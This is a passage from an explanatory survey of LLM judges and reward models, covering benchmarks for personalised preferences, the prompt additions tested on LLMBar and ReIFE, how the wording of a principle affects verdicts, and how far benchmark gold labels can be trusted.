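That last figure is partly a result of filtering, because the researchers kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly every time when given only the relevant statements. The figure shows that the remaining pairs can be answered, but judges would probably do worse on unfiltered ones. The drop of about 25 points is more informative because the pairs are the same and only the amount of other material in the profile changes.

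Some of that other material may be relevant too. The user who does not consider God important also belongs to no church, but agrees that religion is more about following norms and ceremonies than about doing good. A careful reader might take all of this into account, while the gold label depends on a single statement. In most cases, the other statements probably support the same answer or have no bearing on it.

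The table gives two judges' accuracy, in percent, on the pairs that vary in length. The paper lists nearly the same figures for reading difficulty and confidence. Separate measurements would hardly ever match this closely, so the paper's breakdown by style is unreliable.

| Profile given | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Flash, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
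| Styles only | 60.6 | 60.5 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Both, no priority | 66.4 | 70.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Both, values first | 67.3 | 73.5 | 71.1 | 69.7 |
| Both, style first | 63.7 | 61.6 | 68.4 | 67.3 |

A judge that uses only part of the profile can't reliably get every pair right. Suppose the labels are the same in every setting. A judge that applies the styles perfectly but doesn't use the values gets both style pairs right, guesses on the two pairs with matching styles, and gets one of the other two right, for an average of four out of six, or 67%. A judge that uses only the values gets all four stance pairs right and guesses on the two style pairs, for an average of 83%.

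With styles alone, both judges in the table came fairly close to their limit of 67%. With values alone and step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1-mini scored 67.4% and Gemini 62.9%, far below the limit of 83%. The judges used the four style statements well but the 200 value statements much less well. Recognising a stance may also be harder than recognising a long answer, but the score of over 99% with only the relevant statements suggests this is a small part of the problem.

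The reward models did even worse with values. For users with traditional and survival values, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B scored 45.3% without a profile, 52.2% when given the values and 59.9% when given the styles.

### What step-by-step reasoning changed

Reasoning raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by about 6 points when the prompt put values first, but did not help when the prompt gave only styles. Qwen-2.5-7B gained 2 to 4 points when given values. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini did not improve, although Gemini was at a disadvantage because the researchers turned off its built-in reasoning and capped its output at 800 tokens.

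In one example, GPT-4.1-mini judged replies about belief in God on behalf of a secular user. When it answered directly, it chose the religious reply. When it reasoned first, it began by citing the statement that God is not important in the user's life, and chose correctly.

The other question was about abortion, and the user's values were traditional. The model again chose correctly after reasoning, but it never mentioned the user's view of abortion, which should have been in the profile. It listed more than a dozen other beliefs, including views on working mothers, immigration and religious upbringing, and inferred that such a person would probably oppose abortion. This shortcut works for users whose opinions fit a familiar pattern, but it would fail for a religious conservative who supports abortion rights, the kind of user for whom a profile is most useful.

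### When values and style conflict

In one of the six pairs, the user has to give up either the preferred stance or the preferred style. When the prompt set no priority, the judges chose the preferred style roughly 66% of the time and the preferred stance 34%, an average gap of 32.8 percentage points. For Skywork-Qwen-3-8B the gap was 46.6 points.

A profile has about 200 value statements and only four style statements, so the judges might have found the style statements more easily. When Ghate and colleagues tested this by cutting the value statements to four, at least one of them relevant, the judges still favoured style.

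It is debatable whether this is an error, because nobody told the judges which preference mattered more. Most people would probably mind a cold tone less than an answer that leans against their convictions, but the profile doesn't include this. The benchmark counts the value-aligned reply as correct, so a judge that always chose the reply in the preferred style in these pairs and made no other mistakes would score 83%.

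GPT-4.1-mini scored lower when the prompt put style first than when it put values first, even though the judges lean towards style anyway. This might be because the value-aligned reply was still labelled correct in the conflicting pairs, so a judge that followed the instruction would be marked wrong on them.

### Default leanings

When given no user profile, all six judges tended to prefer secular replies. They largely agreed on favouring replies that treat God as unimportant, put quality of life above security, and show little national pride or respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Most of them also preferred longer, colder and more difficult prose, though Gemini clearly preferred short answers.

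These leanings may explain why scores without a profile fall below 50%. Every style preference appears equally often among the users, so a judge's preference for long answers can't lower its average. Values aren't guaranteed to be balanced this way, and a judge that leans secular will lose points if more of the selected respondents hold traditional views. When given a profile, the judges were only 1 to 2 points more accurate for secular users than for traditional ones.

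Some of the leanings probably predate any training on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared reward models built on different base models and found that they inherited the base models' differences in values, even when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. *Reward Model Perspectives* measured the opinions that reward models favour on controversial topics and found them poorly aligned with those of several demographic groups. A developer who leaves the user's values out of the prompt therefore still applies some set of values.

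### Real people's choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark built from choices that 854 people made between answers to their own questions. The group included 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. PRISM participants rated answers from 1 to 100, so the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise comparisons and dropped pairs with nearly equal ratings.

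The benchmark includes only users with at least five pairs. GPT-4o-mini selected questions for which the best answer could depend on the person, and the benchmark includes only the pairs from these on which five AI judges disagreed most. This left 1,338 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with a median of 7 per user, and 16,705 from PRISM, with a median of 22. The disagreement filter removes pairs in which one answer is better for almost everyone, and it also pushes the scores of similar AI judges towards 50%.

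The table shows accuracy in percent for judges based on Llama-3.3-70B. A persona is a description of the user that the model writes from some of the user's past choices. The last two rows show reward models that Ryan and colleagues trained on data from the same two sources.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no information about the user | 56.7 | 54.4 |
| Prompted, with demographic details | – | 53.9 |
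| Prompted, with notes from past conversations | 57.6 | 54.2 |
| Prompted, with a persona | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Prompted, with selected past choices | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Prompted, with a persona and past choices | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Trained, no information about the user | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| Trained, with a persona | 72.2 | 64.0 |

Giving the prompted judge the user's past choices improved its results by 3 to 5 points, while demographic details and personas on their own did not help. On Chatbot Arena, each additional past choice added about 0.8 points. The margins of error for prompted judges are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and a little over 1 on PRISM, so the gain on PRISM is more certain.

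Even without any information about the user, the trained reward model scored much higher than any prompted judge. It had learned what users of these two platforms tend to like, and those general preferences predicted an individual's choice better than the individual's own history did. Adding a persona raised its score by less than a point, well within the margin of error. A personalised reward model that scores 72% on this benchmark may therefore get almost none of that score from personalisation.

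Other judges gave mixed results. With a personal prompt, GPT-4o-mini improved from 56.1% to 58.9% on PRISM, but Gemini-2.5-Pro fell from 68.1% to 66.4% on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on the published Chatbot Arena data, which would raise its score without a profile.

The weak effect of personas may be due to their quality. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini compared these statements with the personas and rated 56% of the personas a strong match with the right user's statement and 46–47% a match with a random user's. The personas contain some information about their users, but much of it would fit anyone.

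A stronger judge may benefit more from such descriptions. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 was consistently more accurate on PRISM when the prompt included users' stated preferences. A persona that o3 had inferred itself was among the additions that helped most.

### Real questions with written rubrics

*Personalized RewardBench*, which Ma, Gao and colleagues released in April 2026, is a separate benchmark despite its similar name. It has 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user, on arts, lifestyle and society. The questions and the users' earlier posts come from the existing LaMP-QA dataset, as does a rubric for each question listing about five points the user wanted the answer to cover. For each pair, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. The users are real, but they never saw the answers.

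The highest score in the main results is 75.9%, from Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models perform poorly at personalisation, but the prompts for these results contained no information about the user, so the scores measure how well a model can do on this test from general preferences alone. When given the true rubric, Gemini-3-Flash scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Those scores also partly reflect the test's design, because Gemini-3-Flash had written the answers to fit or avoid the rubric.

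A difference in quality, as well as the overlap between personal and general preferences, may help explain the high scores without a profile. Human raters gave the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, and the rejected answers also scored lower on factuality and relevance. Ma and colleagues describe the general quality of the two as equivalent, but a reward model that responded to this difference would choose correctly more often than not. Writing style is a less likely cause, because the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than about 2 points when another model paraphrased all the answers.

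To test whether judges could use a profile, the researchers added ten of the user's earlier posts to the prompt, which lowered accuracy. They then trained a separate model, called a planner, to read the question and the posts and list the points the user would probably want covered. Judges that received this list instead of the posts regained the accuracy they had without a profile and often exceeded it.

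The planner does the searching that the judges in *EVALUESTEER* did badly, so the judge only has to apply a short rubric. But errors in the rubric carry over into the judgment, and the remaining gap to 98% suggests that the rubric often misses what the user wanted.

Training a reward model to read profiles has not closed the gap either. Ma and colleagues compared five training methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and adding a profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons. But the best of these models scored 70.5% on lifestyle questions with a profile, while Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.9% on the same questions without one.

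### Known preferences and observed choices

With invented users, the researchers know the correct answer because they set the preference, and they can run a flip test by changing one statement in the profile. But the label assumes that people would choose replies in line with their survey answers, and none of the survey respondents saw the replies. Someone who does not consider God important might still prefer the religious reply because it is more interesting or better written.

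Real choices don't need this assumption, but they are noisy because people get tired, skim long answers and change their minds. Suppose a user's choice matches a stable preference with probability p on every pair. The user would then give the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If users repeat 80% of their choices, p is about 0.89, and a judge that predicted their stable preferences perfectly would score 89%. If they repeat 68%, the limit is 80%. Nobody can tell how far a score of 64% on PRISM is from the best possible score without measuring how often users repeat their choices.

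Users also rarely explain their choices. If someone picks a long, sceptical answer over a short, religious one, the reason could be the length, the scepticism or something else. Ryan and colleagues call this preference attribution and consider it one of the main obstacles to learning from a few choices. On a benchmark of real choices, a judge's verdict could differ from the user's choice because the judge misunderstood the user, because it understood the user but misjudged the answers, or because the user chose carelessly.

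Having other people judge on the user's behalf does not solve the problem. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators rated personalised answers and agreed only moderately. Reward models trained to predict these ratings had a rank correlation with them of about 0.3, roughly the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acting as judges. Because the annotators disagreed this much, the low correlation is hard to attribute to the models alone. The paper argues that the user a personalised answer was written for is the best person to rate it.

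### Steering by examples

A reward model can also take a user's past choices as input, without a description. In Hong, Tang and colleagues' *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, the model's prompt contains examples, each with a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, followed by the answer to be scored.

The model outputs two numbers for each answer, a utility u and an evidence score s. For a pair of answers, the difference in utility gives the probability μ that the first is preferred, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The two evidence scores combine into a positive number τ, which measures the model's certainty about μ. Together, μ and τ define a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1.

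Training rewards the model for predicting the preferred answer but penalises it for moving away from a uniform distribution, in which every value of μ is equally likely. The penalty shrinks as the number of examples N grows. At the standard setting of the penalty, the ideal prediction for a training pair is μ = (N + 1)/(N + 2). This gives the preferred answer a probability of 67% with one example and 94% with sixteen. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no such limit, so its probabilities can approach 100%.

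Accuracy on RM-Bench, where the criterion is correctness, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of examples grew. Hong and colleagues also reversed a varying share of the examples in a set of moral dilemmas. The model's preferences matched the mixture more closely than a generative judge's did, so examples can convey the strength of a user's preference as well as its direction.

With examples, users don't have to put their tastes into words, and the model doesn't have to search a list of 200 statements. But several standards can fit the same examples. In an experiment described in *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?*, a forum post about a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, researchers showed language models choices in which a value always came with a particular writing style, such as kindness expressed formally. They then separated the two, so that the kind option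 was casual. On average, the nine models chose the option with the original value only 30% of the time and otherwise chose the one with the original style. They chose correctly when the researchers told them which option embodied which value.

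## Prompts that make judges keep to the criterion

Rewriting a judge's prompt takes minutes and doesn't require the labelled data and computing time needed to train a new judge. Zeng and colleagues used LLMBar to measure how much a better prompt can improve a judge, keeping the model the same and adding instructions or steps to the plain prompt.

### Additions to the plain prompt

They tried these additions:

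- **Rules.** The judge should first consider whether an answer carries out the instruction precisely, and only then its helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. An answer should contain neither more nor less than the instruction asks for, and the order of the answers should not matter.
- **Self-generated metrics.** The judge first writes up to three questions that a good answer to this instruction should satisfy. For "Give three tips for staying healthy", GPT-4's first question was whether the answer gives exactly three tips.
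- **Self-generated reference.** The judge first answers the instruction itself, then compares the two answers with its own in view. In the cube pair, a judge that works out 96 for itself can see that only one answer matches.
- **Swap and synthesise.** The judge compares the answers in both orders and explains each verdict. If the verdicts conflict, it reads both explanations and makes a final decision.
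- **Chain of thought.** The judge writes a brief explanation before its verdict.

Zeng and colleagues tested the last four only together with the rules. The table gives percent accuracy on the adversarial set, with the four subsets weighted equally.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1 | 60.7 | 32.6 | 32.0 |
| Rules | 80.8 | 65.2 | 37.1 | 30.6 |
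| Rules, chain of thought | 76.6 | 55.1 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Rules, swap and synthesise | 80.1 | 63.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Rules, metrics | 82.0 | 66.1 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Rules, reference | 82.6 | 66.3 | 41.5 | 31.7 |
| Rules, metrics, reference | 82.8 | 69.5 | 43.4 | 38.9 |

The rules alone account for 7.7 of the 9.7 points that GPT-4 gains from the best prompt. Metrics and a reference might have added more to a prompt without the rules, but the table includes no such prompt.

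The rules raised GPT-4's score by 14.5 points on Neighbor and 9.8 on GPTInst, two test sets where the wrong answer suits a different instruction, but by only 1.1 on GPTOut.

The rules probably help mainly because the first one states the standard used to label LLMBar's answers. The second rule penalizes padded answers, which are often the wrong ones in this set. A developer with another criterion therefore shouldn't copy these rules. If the criterion were "prefer detail", for example, the second rule would steer the judge toward the wrong answers. It is still worth stating explicitly, as these rules do, which standard takes priority when two conflict.

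Other additions did not make GPT-4 more accurate. It scored 79.7% with one worked example added to the rules, 79.5% with two, and 78.9% when several copies of the model debated in different roles. Swapping and synthesising left accuracy about the same but raised positional agreement from 91% to 96%.

### Why explanations made GPT-4 worse

GPT-4 scored 4.2 points lower when it explained its choice first than when it was given the rules alone. Zeng and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often leaned more strongly towards the superficially better answer, possibly because a brief explanation tends to list an answer's merits, and a long, polished answer offers more of them.

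PaLM 2 lost 10 points, and its positional agreement fell from 72% to 40%. LLaMA-2 and ChatGPT gained 2 to 3 points, but this may not be a real improvement, because their positional agreement also fell and their scores had started far below 50%. A judge with a score that low can raise it simply by letting the order of the answers decide more of its verdicts.

Working out an answer first can help much more than explaining a choice. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on two small sets of two-digit additions, one in ordinary base 10 and one in base 9:

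| GPT-4's prompt | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 63.9 | 21.3 |
| Rules, chain of thought | 84.3 | 22.2 |
| Rules, metrics, reference | 94.4 | 93.5 |

On base-9 addition, GPT-4 usually chose the wrong sum even with an explanation, perhaps because it was checking the sums in base 10. It was nearly always right when the prompt included metrics and its own answer. The same prompt raised its score only from 46.6% to 55.6% on the Constraint set, where the instruction requires a particular feature of wording.

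### The same additions with 25 models

*ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such gains depend on the judge model. It ran all 375 combinations of 25 open models and 15 prompting methods on LLMBar, MT-Bench and InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific requirements.

Their basic prompt already contains LLMBar's rules, so the experiment tests only the other additions. The table gives average accuracy across the 25 models, in percent.

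| Prompt | LLMBar natural | LLMBar adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 |
| Rules, chain of thought | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| Rules, metrics | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Rules, reference | 76.2 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 65.2 |
| Rules, metrics, reference | 76.6 | 58.3 | 70.0 | 65.6 |
| PRePair | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.7 | 63.8 |
| Aspect by aspect | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 |

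The gains from LLMBar's prompts held up on LLMBar itself but not on other benchmarks. Prompting with both metrics and a reference added 4.8 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 1.9 on its natural ones, but slightly lowered scores on MT-Bench and InstruSum. Chain of thought made no difference on the adversarial pairs, so GPT-4's loss from it was not typical. A majority vote over nine verdicts with explanations scored 54.1%.

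In PRePair, the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them, which added 8.3 points on the adversarial pairs. Judges also gave the same verdict more often when the answers swapped places, so the gain did not come from more guessing. PRePair suits weaker judges best. The highest adversarial score among the 25 models was 84.8% with PRePair, 86.2% with metrics and a reference, and 83.1% with the rules alone.

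The aspect-by-aspect method has the judge compare the answers on several qualities in separate calls before it decides. This method had the best average on the natural pairs and on MT-Bench, but on the adversarial pairs it scored 11 points lower than the rules alone. Even the best of the 25 models reached only 73.0% with it. Scoring several general qualities probably brings back the generic preference that the rules were meant to override. Self-generated metrics also break the judgment into parts, but the judge derives these metrics from the instruction.

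The judge prompts from three public benchmarks show the same trade-off when compared with LLMBar's rules. A prompt that makes a judge stricter about the instruction can make it worse at predicting what people like. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4o scored 84.5% with LLMBar's rules, 78.8% with Arena-Hard's prompt, 75.5% with WildBench's and 70.2% with AlpacaEval's. On MT-Bench, whose labels record which answer people preferred overall, it scored 83% to 84% with the three benchmark prompts and 79.8% with LLMBar's rules.

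Weaker models tended to gain more from a well-chosen prompt. The best alternative to the basic prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's adversarial score by 18.5 points, compared with 4.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Liu and colleagues picked the best prompt for each model after seeing the results, so both gains are probably overestimates. Even with its best prompt, the small model scored 69.4%, well below the large model's 83.1% with the rules alone.

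### Models trained to reason

*ReIFE* includes one early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, o1-mini. With LLMBar's rules, o1-mini scored 88.6% on the adversarial pairs, 4 points above GPT-4o, but 92.5% on the natural pairs, 5 points below GPT-4o.

For models from 2025 and 2026, most of the evidence comes from turning reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by almost 17 points on Chat Hard, which consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, and RewardAnything-8B's by 8 points on RABench. It barely changed Claude Haiku 4.5's score on MCJudgeBench. With user profiles, it clearly helped one of four judges.

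Reasoning therefore seems to help these models more than asking for a brief explanation helped models in 2023. This is probably because they were trained on problems with correct answers, which should encourage them to check an answer rather than describe it.

The prompt still matters for recent models. The written judging guide from Yue and colleagues' method raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on Chat Hard by 7.5 points, about the same gain as GPT-4 got from LLMBar's rules. But the guide may fit Chat Hard unusually well, because Yue and colleagues developed the method on other Chat Hard items.

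None of these comparisons tests LLMBar's additions one at a time. A self-generated reference may add little for a model that already works out its own answer while reasoning, but a rule about priorities gives the model information it can't get by reasoning alone.

### When more detail adds little

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss and colleagues (2024) gave several judges increasingly detailed instructions about the criterion they were to assess, such as coherence. The most detailed instructions improved agreement with human ratings only a little. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model and requires no instructions, sometimes matched the human ratings better than a prompted judge did, especially for textual quality.

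This result is compatible with the gains on LLMBar because the two studies test different situations. Language models already recognize coherent text well, so a longer definition of coherence helps little. If a judge is right on 90% of the items by default, better instructions can add at most 10 points. Zeng and colleagues chose LLMBar's adversarial pairs because default judgments tend to be wrong on them, so instructions have more room to help. The rules raised GPT-4's score by 7.7 points on those pairs but only 2.0 on the natural ones.

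The kind of detail matters too. LLMBar's rules rank one standard above the others, and the expert rubrics in RubricBench often add a requirement the judge would have missed, whereas a fuller description of a familiar quality does neither.

### Two goals without a ranking

Yu and colleagues tested the wording of principles by giving RewardAnything-8B different principles for the same hard RM-Bench pairs, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

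One series of five principles varied the priority of length and accuracy. The first was to prefer long answers and ignore accuracy. The second was to put length first and use accuracy to break ties, the third to weigh them equally, the fourth to put accuracy first and use length to break ties, and the fifth to consider accuracy alone. The model scored 82.5% with accuracy alone and less than a point lower, 81.6%, with accuracy first and length as a tie-breaker. It scored notably lower when the two had equal weight.

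The other series varied the clarity of the principle. The vague principle was "Good responses are preferred." A second principle listed accuracy and detail as goals without ranking them. A third ranked correctness first, detail second and formatting third. The ranked principle did best, and the unranked one could do worse than the vague one.

To see how this can happen, suppose a judge rates the correct short answer 5 for accuracy and 2 for detail, and the wrong long answer 2 for accuracy and 5 for detail. With equal weights, both total 7, so any slight bias decides the verdict. Under the vague principle, the judge uses its own weights, and if those are 70% accuracy and 30% detail, the correct answer wins by 4.1 to 2.9. Naming detail as an equal second goal removes this sensible default without giving the judge another way to break the tie.

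The judge in this example follows its principle exactly. RM-Bench's labels always favour the correct answer, so on the hard pairs a judge that gave the two goals equal weight would score around 50%, and one that followed "only long answers" would score close to zero. The experiment therefore measures how well each principle conveys RM-Bench's own standard, and a judge can score low because it follows its principle well.

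The ranked principle also ends with the statement that a correct, concise answer always beats an incorrect, detailed one. Most hard pairs involve exactly this choice, so that sentence may explain the principle's success more than structure in general does.

### Rewording the criterion

A judge that follows a criterion should give the same verdict when the criterion is reworded. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, had five open models judge all 419 LLMBar pairs under three wordings. The first asked for the better or correct answer, the second told the judge to reject any answer with a material error, and the third told it to check factual support and compliance with the instruction before choosing. The judges saw each pair in both orders and replied with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing.

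With the first wording, the majority verdict of the five models was wrong on 37.1% of the pairs. If it was right on 90% of the natural pairs, it was right on only about 54% of the adversarial ones. So newer models can still be near chance on adversarial pairs when the prompt is vague and leaves no room for reasoning. Ba and colleagues do not report accuracy for each wording, so it is unclear whether the stricter ones helped.

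They used the six combinations of wording and order to estimate, without any labels, which majority verdicts are likely to be wrong. Their risk score combines how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and how much the verdicts change with wording and order. In the half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores, 23.8% of the verdicts were wrong. When a simpler method based only on the votes chose the half, 26.5% were wrong, a difference of about one pair on test sets of 83.

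The sensitivity part is weak evidence about rewording. The statistical model behind it assumes that a given wording shifts the log-odds of choosing answer A by the same amount on every pair. A shift of 0.5 moves a probability of 50% to 62%, but moves 95% only to 97%. Measured sensitivity is therefore high wherever the panel is undecided, whether or not rewording changed the verdict on that pair. A wording that made judges more accurate could also go unnoticed, because it would push them towards A on some pairs and away from A on others, and the average shift could be close to zero. A more direct test would count how often the verdict on each pair changes between wordings and compare that with how often it changes between repeated runs of one wording.

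### Fixing the scoring procedure

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, try to prevent a judge from interpreting a rubric anew for each answer. Their method, RULERS, has three steps:

1. A language model turns the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of the score levels and rules for evidence. The program stores this version and uses it unchanged for every answer.
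2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites passages from the answer. A program checks the citations where it can.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 answers with human scores, converts the marks into scores on the human graders' scale.

On a set of student essays, this raised GPT-4o's agreement with human graders from 0.44 to 0.71, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences in score more heavily. CheckEval, an earlier checklist method without the third step, scored 0.45. On summaries judged by Llama-3.1-8B, however, RULERS scored 0.21, lower than CheckEval's 0.26.

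The comparison gives RULERS an advantage, because the other methods did not get the 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues report that control experiments rule out calibration as the whole explanation. They also found that RULERS gave more stable scores when they reworded the rubric without changing its meaning.

Using a fixed checklist ensures that every answer is judged by the same standard, but that standard may not be the intended one. If the checklist misstates the rubric, the mistake affects every score, though a person can find it by reading one checklist instead of hundreds of separate explanations. The third step, calibration, can pull scores towards the graders' habits and away from the written criterion if the graders rewarded something that the rubric leaves out.

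The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) groups RULERS with DeCE, which assesses precision and recall separately so that one judgment doesn't interfere with the other. According to the survey, DeCE agreed with experts better than a judge that scored each answer directly.

### Choosing and testing a prompt

The most dependable step is to state which standard takes priority when two conflict, as in "among correct answers, prefer the shorter one". A developer can find the conflicts that matter by collecting answers that are good in general but break the criterion, and then write a rule for each kind.

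The choice of model should come first, because clear rules don't make a weak judge good. LLMBar's rules, for example, didn't help ChatGPT. In *ReIFE*, the 25 models ranked almost the same with the basic prompt as they did on average across all 15 methods (correlation 0.98). A developer can therefore compare models with a single sensible prompt and refine it afterwards.

Having the judge write its own reference answer is worth an extra call when it can work out the correct answer, as in arithmetic. This is less useful for open-ended requests, where a good answer may look nothing like the judge's own. Lists of general qualities are best left out of the prompt unless the aim is to predict overall human preference.

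A judge needs to be checked against human labels again whenever its criterion changes. *PReMISE* treats one judge model with two different rubrics as two evaluators, and Bagaria and colleagues recommend testing how much a rubric's wording affects verdicts before relying on the rubric.

Such a check needs many labelled pairs to detect a small gain. Suppose only one of two prompts leads to the right verdict on 15% of the pairs. With 100 pairs, the difference in accuracy between the prompts has a standard error of almost 4 points. A gain of 8 points, about what GPT-4 got from LLMBar's rules, would be barely distinguishable from chance. A gain of 2 points, about the further improvement from adding metrics and a reference, would take roughly 1,500 pairs to detect with the same confidence.

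## How far the correct answers can be trusted

Wrong gold labels pull down the scores of good judges. If a share m of the labels on a set of pairs is wrong at random, a judge that is truly right on a share t of the pairs scores t(1 − m) + (1 − t)m. With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and a judge that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16.

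### Where the labels come from

| Benchmark | Who or what sets the label | Human figures | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | The researchers, who wrote or repaired the pairs | Two other authors agreed on 75 of 80 pairs | Small sample |
| RABench | Four AI judges | Two annotators agreed on 89% of approvals, kappa 0.57 | People approved rankings but did not make any |
| PrincipleBench | Three annotators, all in agreement | No agreement rate reported | Only clear cases remain |
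| Multi-Crit | Three of nine PhD students | Kappa 0.718 (open-ended) and 0.805 (reasoning) | The students settled their readings in advance |
| EVALUESTEER | Construction: GPT-4o wrote each reply to a set stance and style | 98.6% of checked samples valid, 95.5% agreement | Whether real users would choose that reply |

The human check on *EVALUESTEER* covered 10 of its 24 survey statements. It tested whether the replies had the intended stance and style, which are what a model is most likely to get wrong when it writes replies to instructions.

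### What agreement between people implies

Zeng and colleagues asked two of the paper's authors who had not curated LLMBar to judge the same 80 random pairs from it. The two agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones, or 94% overall. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 70% to 97% for the natural pairs and 86% to 98% for the adversarial ones, so the sample is too small to show which set has the more accurate labels. Agreement here means that the two authors chose the same answer, even if it was the one marked as wrong.

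A judge can score above 95% even when annotators agree only 95% of the time. If two annotators are each right with probability p and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². At 95% agreement, each is right about 97% of the time, and a better judge could score higher than either.

Multi-Crit's kappas are a little lower than LLMBar's agreement would imply. If chance agreement between two answers is about 50%, LLMBar's 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.88. Ignoring ties, Multi-Crit's kappas of 0.718 and 0.805 correspond to agreement of about 86% and 90%. The difference is unsurprising, since people are more likely to disagree about which caption is more expressive than about which answer follows an instruction.

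Before the main labelling, Multi-Crit's annotators labelled 20 examples alone, then discussed them with the project lead until they all read the criteria the same way. This makes the labels more consistent, but it can add rules that aren't in the written criteria. If the group decides that a metaphor counts as expressive only when it fits the image, a judge given only the written criterion will lose points for not following that rule.

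Xiong and colleagues compared annotators' agreement on nine criteria with the accuracy of the best closed model on each, and found a correlation of 0.73. They kept a label only if all three annotators agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie, so annotators' mistakes can explain little of the correlation. More likely, criteria that people find hard to interpret are also hard for models. For open models the correlation was 0.36, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine data points.

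Wang and colleagues required all three annotators to agree on each PrincipleBench label to keep out errors. If each annotator is wrong on 8% of items and the errors are unrelated, fewer than one unanimous label in a thousand is wrong. But requiring agreement does not catch a mistake that all three make, such as accepting a false claim that sounds true.

### Approving a ranking and producing one

RABench's 89% agreement sounds close to LLMBar's 94%, but its annotators only accepted or rejected a finished ranking.

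The two annotators agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57, so chance agreement e satisfies (0.89 − e)/(1 − e) = 0.57, which gives e = 0.32/0.43, or about 74%. If both annotators accepted the same share a of the rankings, then a² + (1 − a)² = 0.74, so a is about 85%. An annotator who accepted every ranking without reading it would then agree with either of them about 85% of the time, only four points less than the two annotators agreed with each other.

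The two annotators agreed in rejecting about 10% of the rankings and disagreed on another 11%. So when one annotator rejected a ranking, the other accepted it more than a third of the time.

The overlap between the two annotators' rejections gives a rough estimate of how many bad rankings both missed, just as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If every rejection was justified and the annotators spotted bad rankings independently, each caught about 63% of the bad rankings, and about 24% of all rankings were bad, including about 3% that both missed. About 4% of the rankings that Yu and colleagues kept would then be bad. The true share is higher if both annotators tended to miss the same subtle errors, and lower if some rejections were mistaken.

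Even a sound approval of a ranking is weaker evidence than a ranking made from scratch. Suppose eight answers are ranked and three separate pairs of neighbours are near-ties. An annotator would approve any of the eight orders these near-ties allow, but the gold label contains only one. A judge that ranks everything else correctly can still be marked wrong on 3 of the 28 pairs, or 11%, and on 5% on average if it settles the near-ties at random. The highest achievable score on RABench is therefore probably below 100%, and GPT-4.1's lead of 0.6 points over RewardAnything could come entirely from near-ties.

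Seeing a finished ranking may also draw annotators towards it. Yu and colleagues could have measured this by asking people to rank a sample of the answers without seeing the consensus, but they report no such test.

### Judges that helped to write the labels

GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro helped label RABench, and Yu and colleagues then ranked these models by those labels. This can give them an advantage over models that didn't help. Suppose four judges each get 80% of pairs right, their errors are unrelated, and a pair is labeled only if at least three of them agree. Each of the four will match 87% of the labels, while an equally accurate fifth judge that didn't help label the pairs will match 78%. Real judges share many errors, so the advantage is smaller if the fifth judge shares them too and larger if it doesn't.

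An advantage of that size could account for most of GPT-4.1's 11-point lead over FsfairX, the best reward model on the leaderboard that had no link to the labels. RewardAnything's tie with GPT-4.1 is also weaker evidence, because its training rankings came from the same four judges, so its score shows how well an 8-billion-parameter model can reproduce their standard. The human check does not solve this problem, because annotators could remove a ranking but not replace it.

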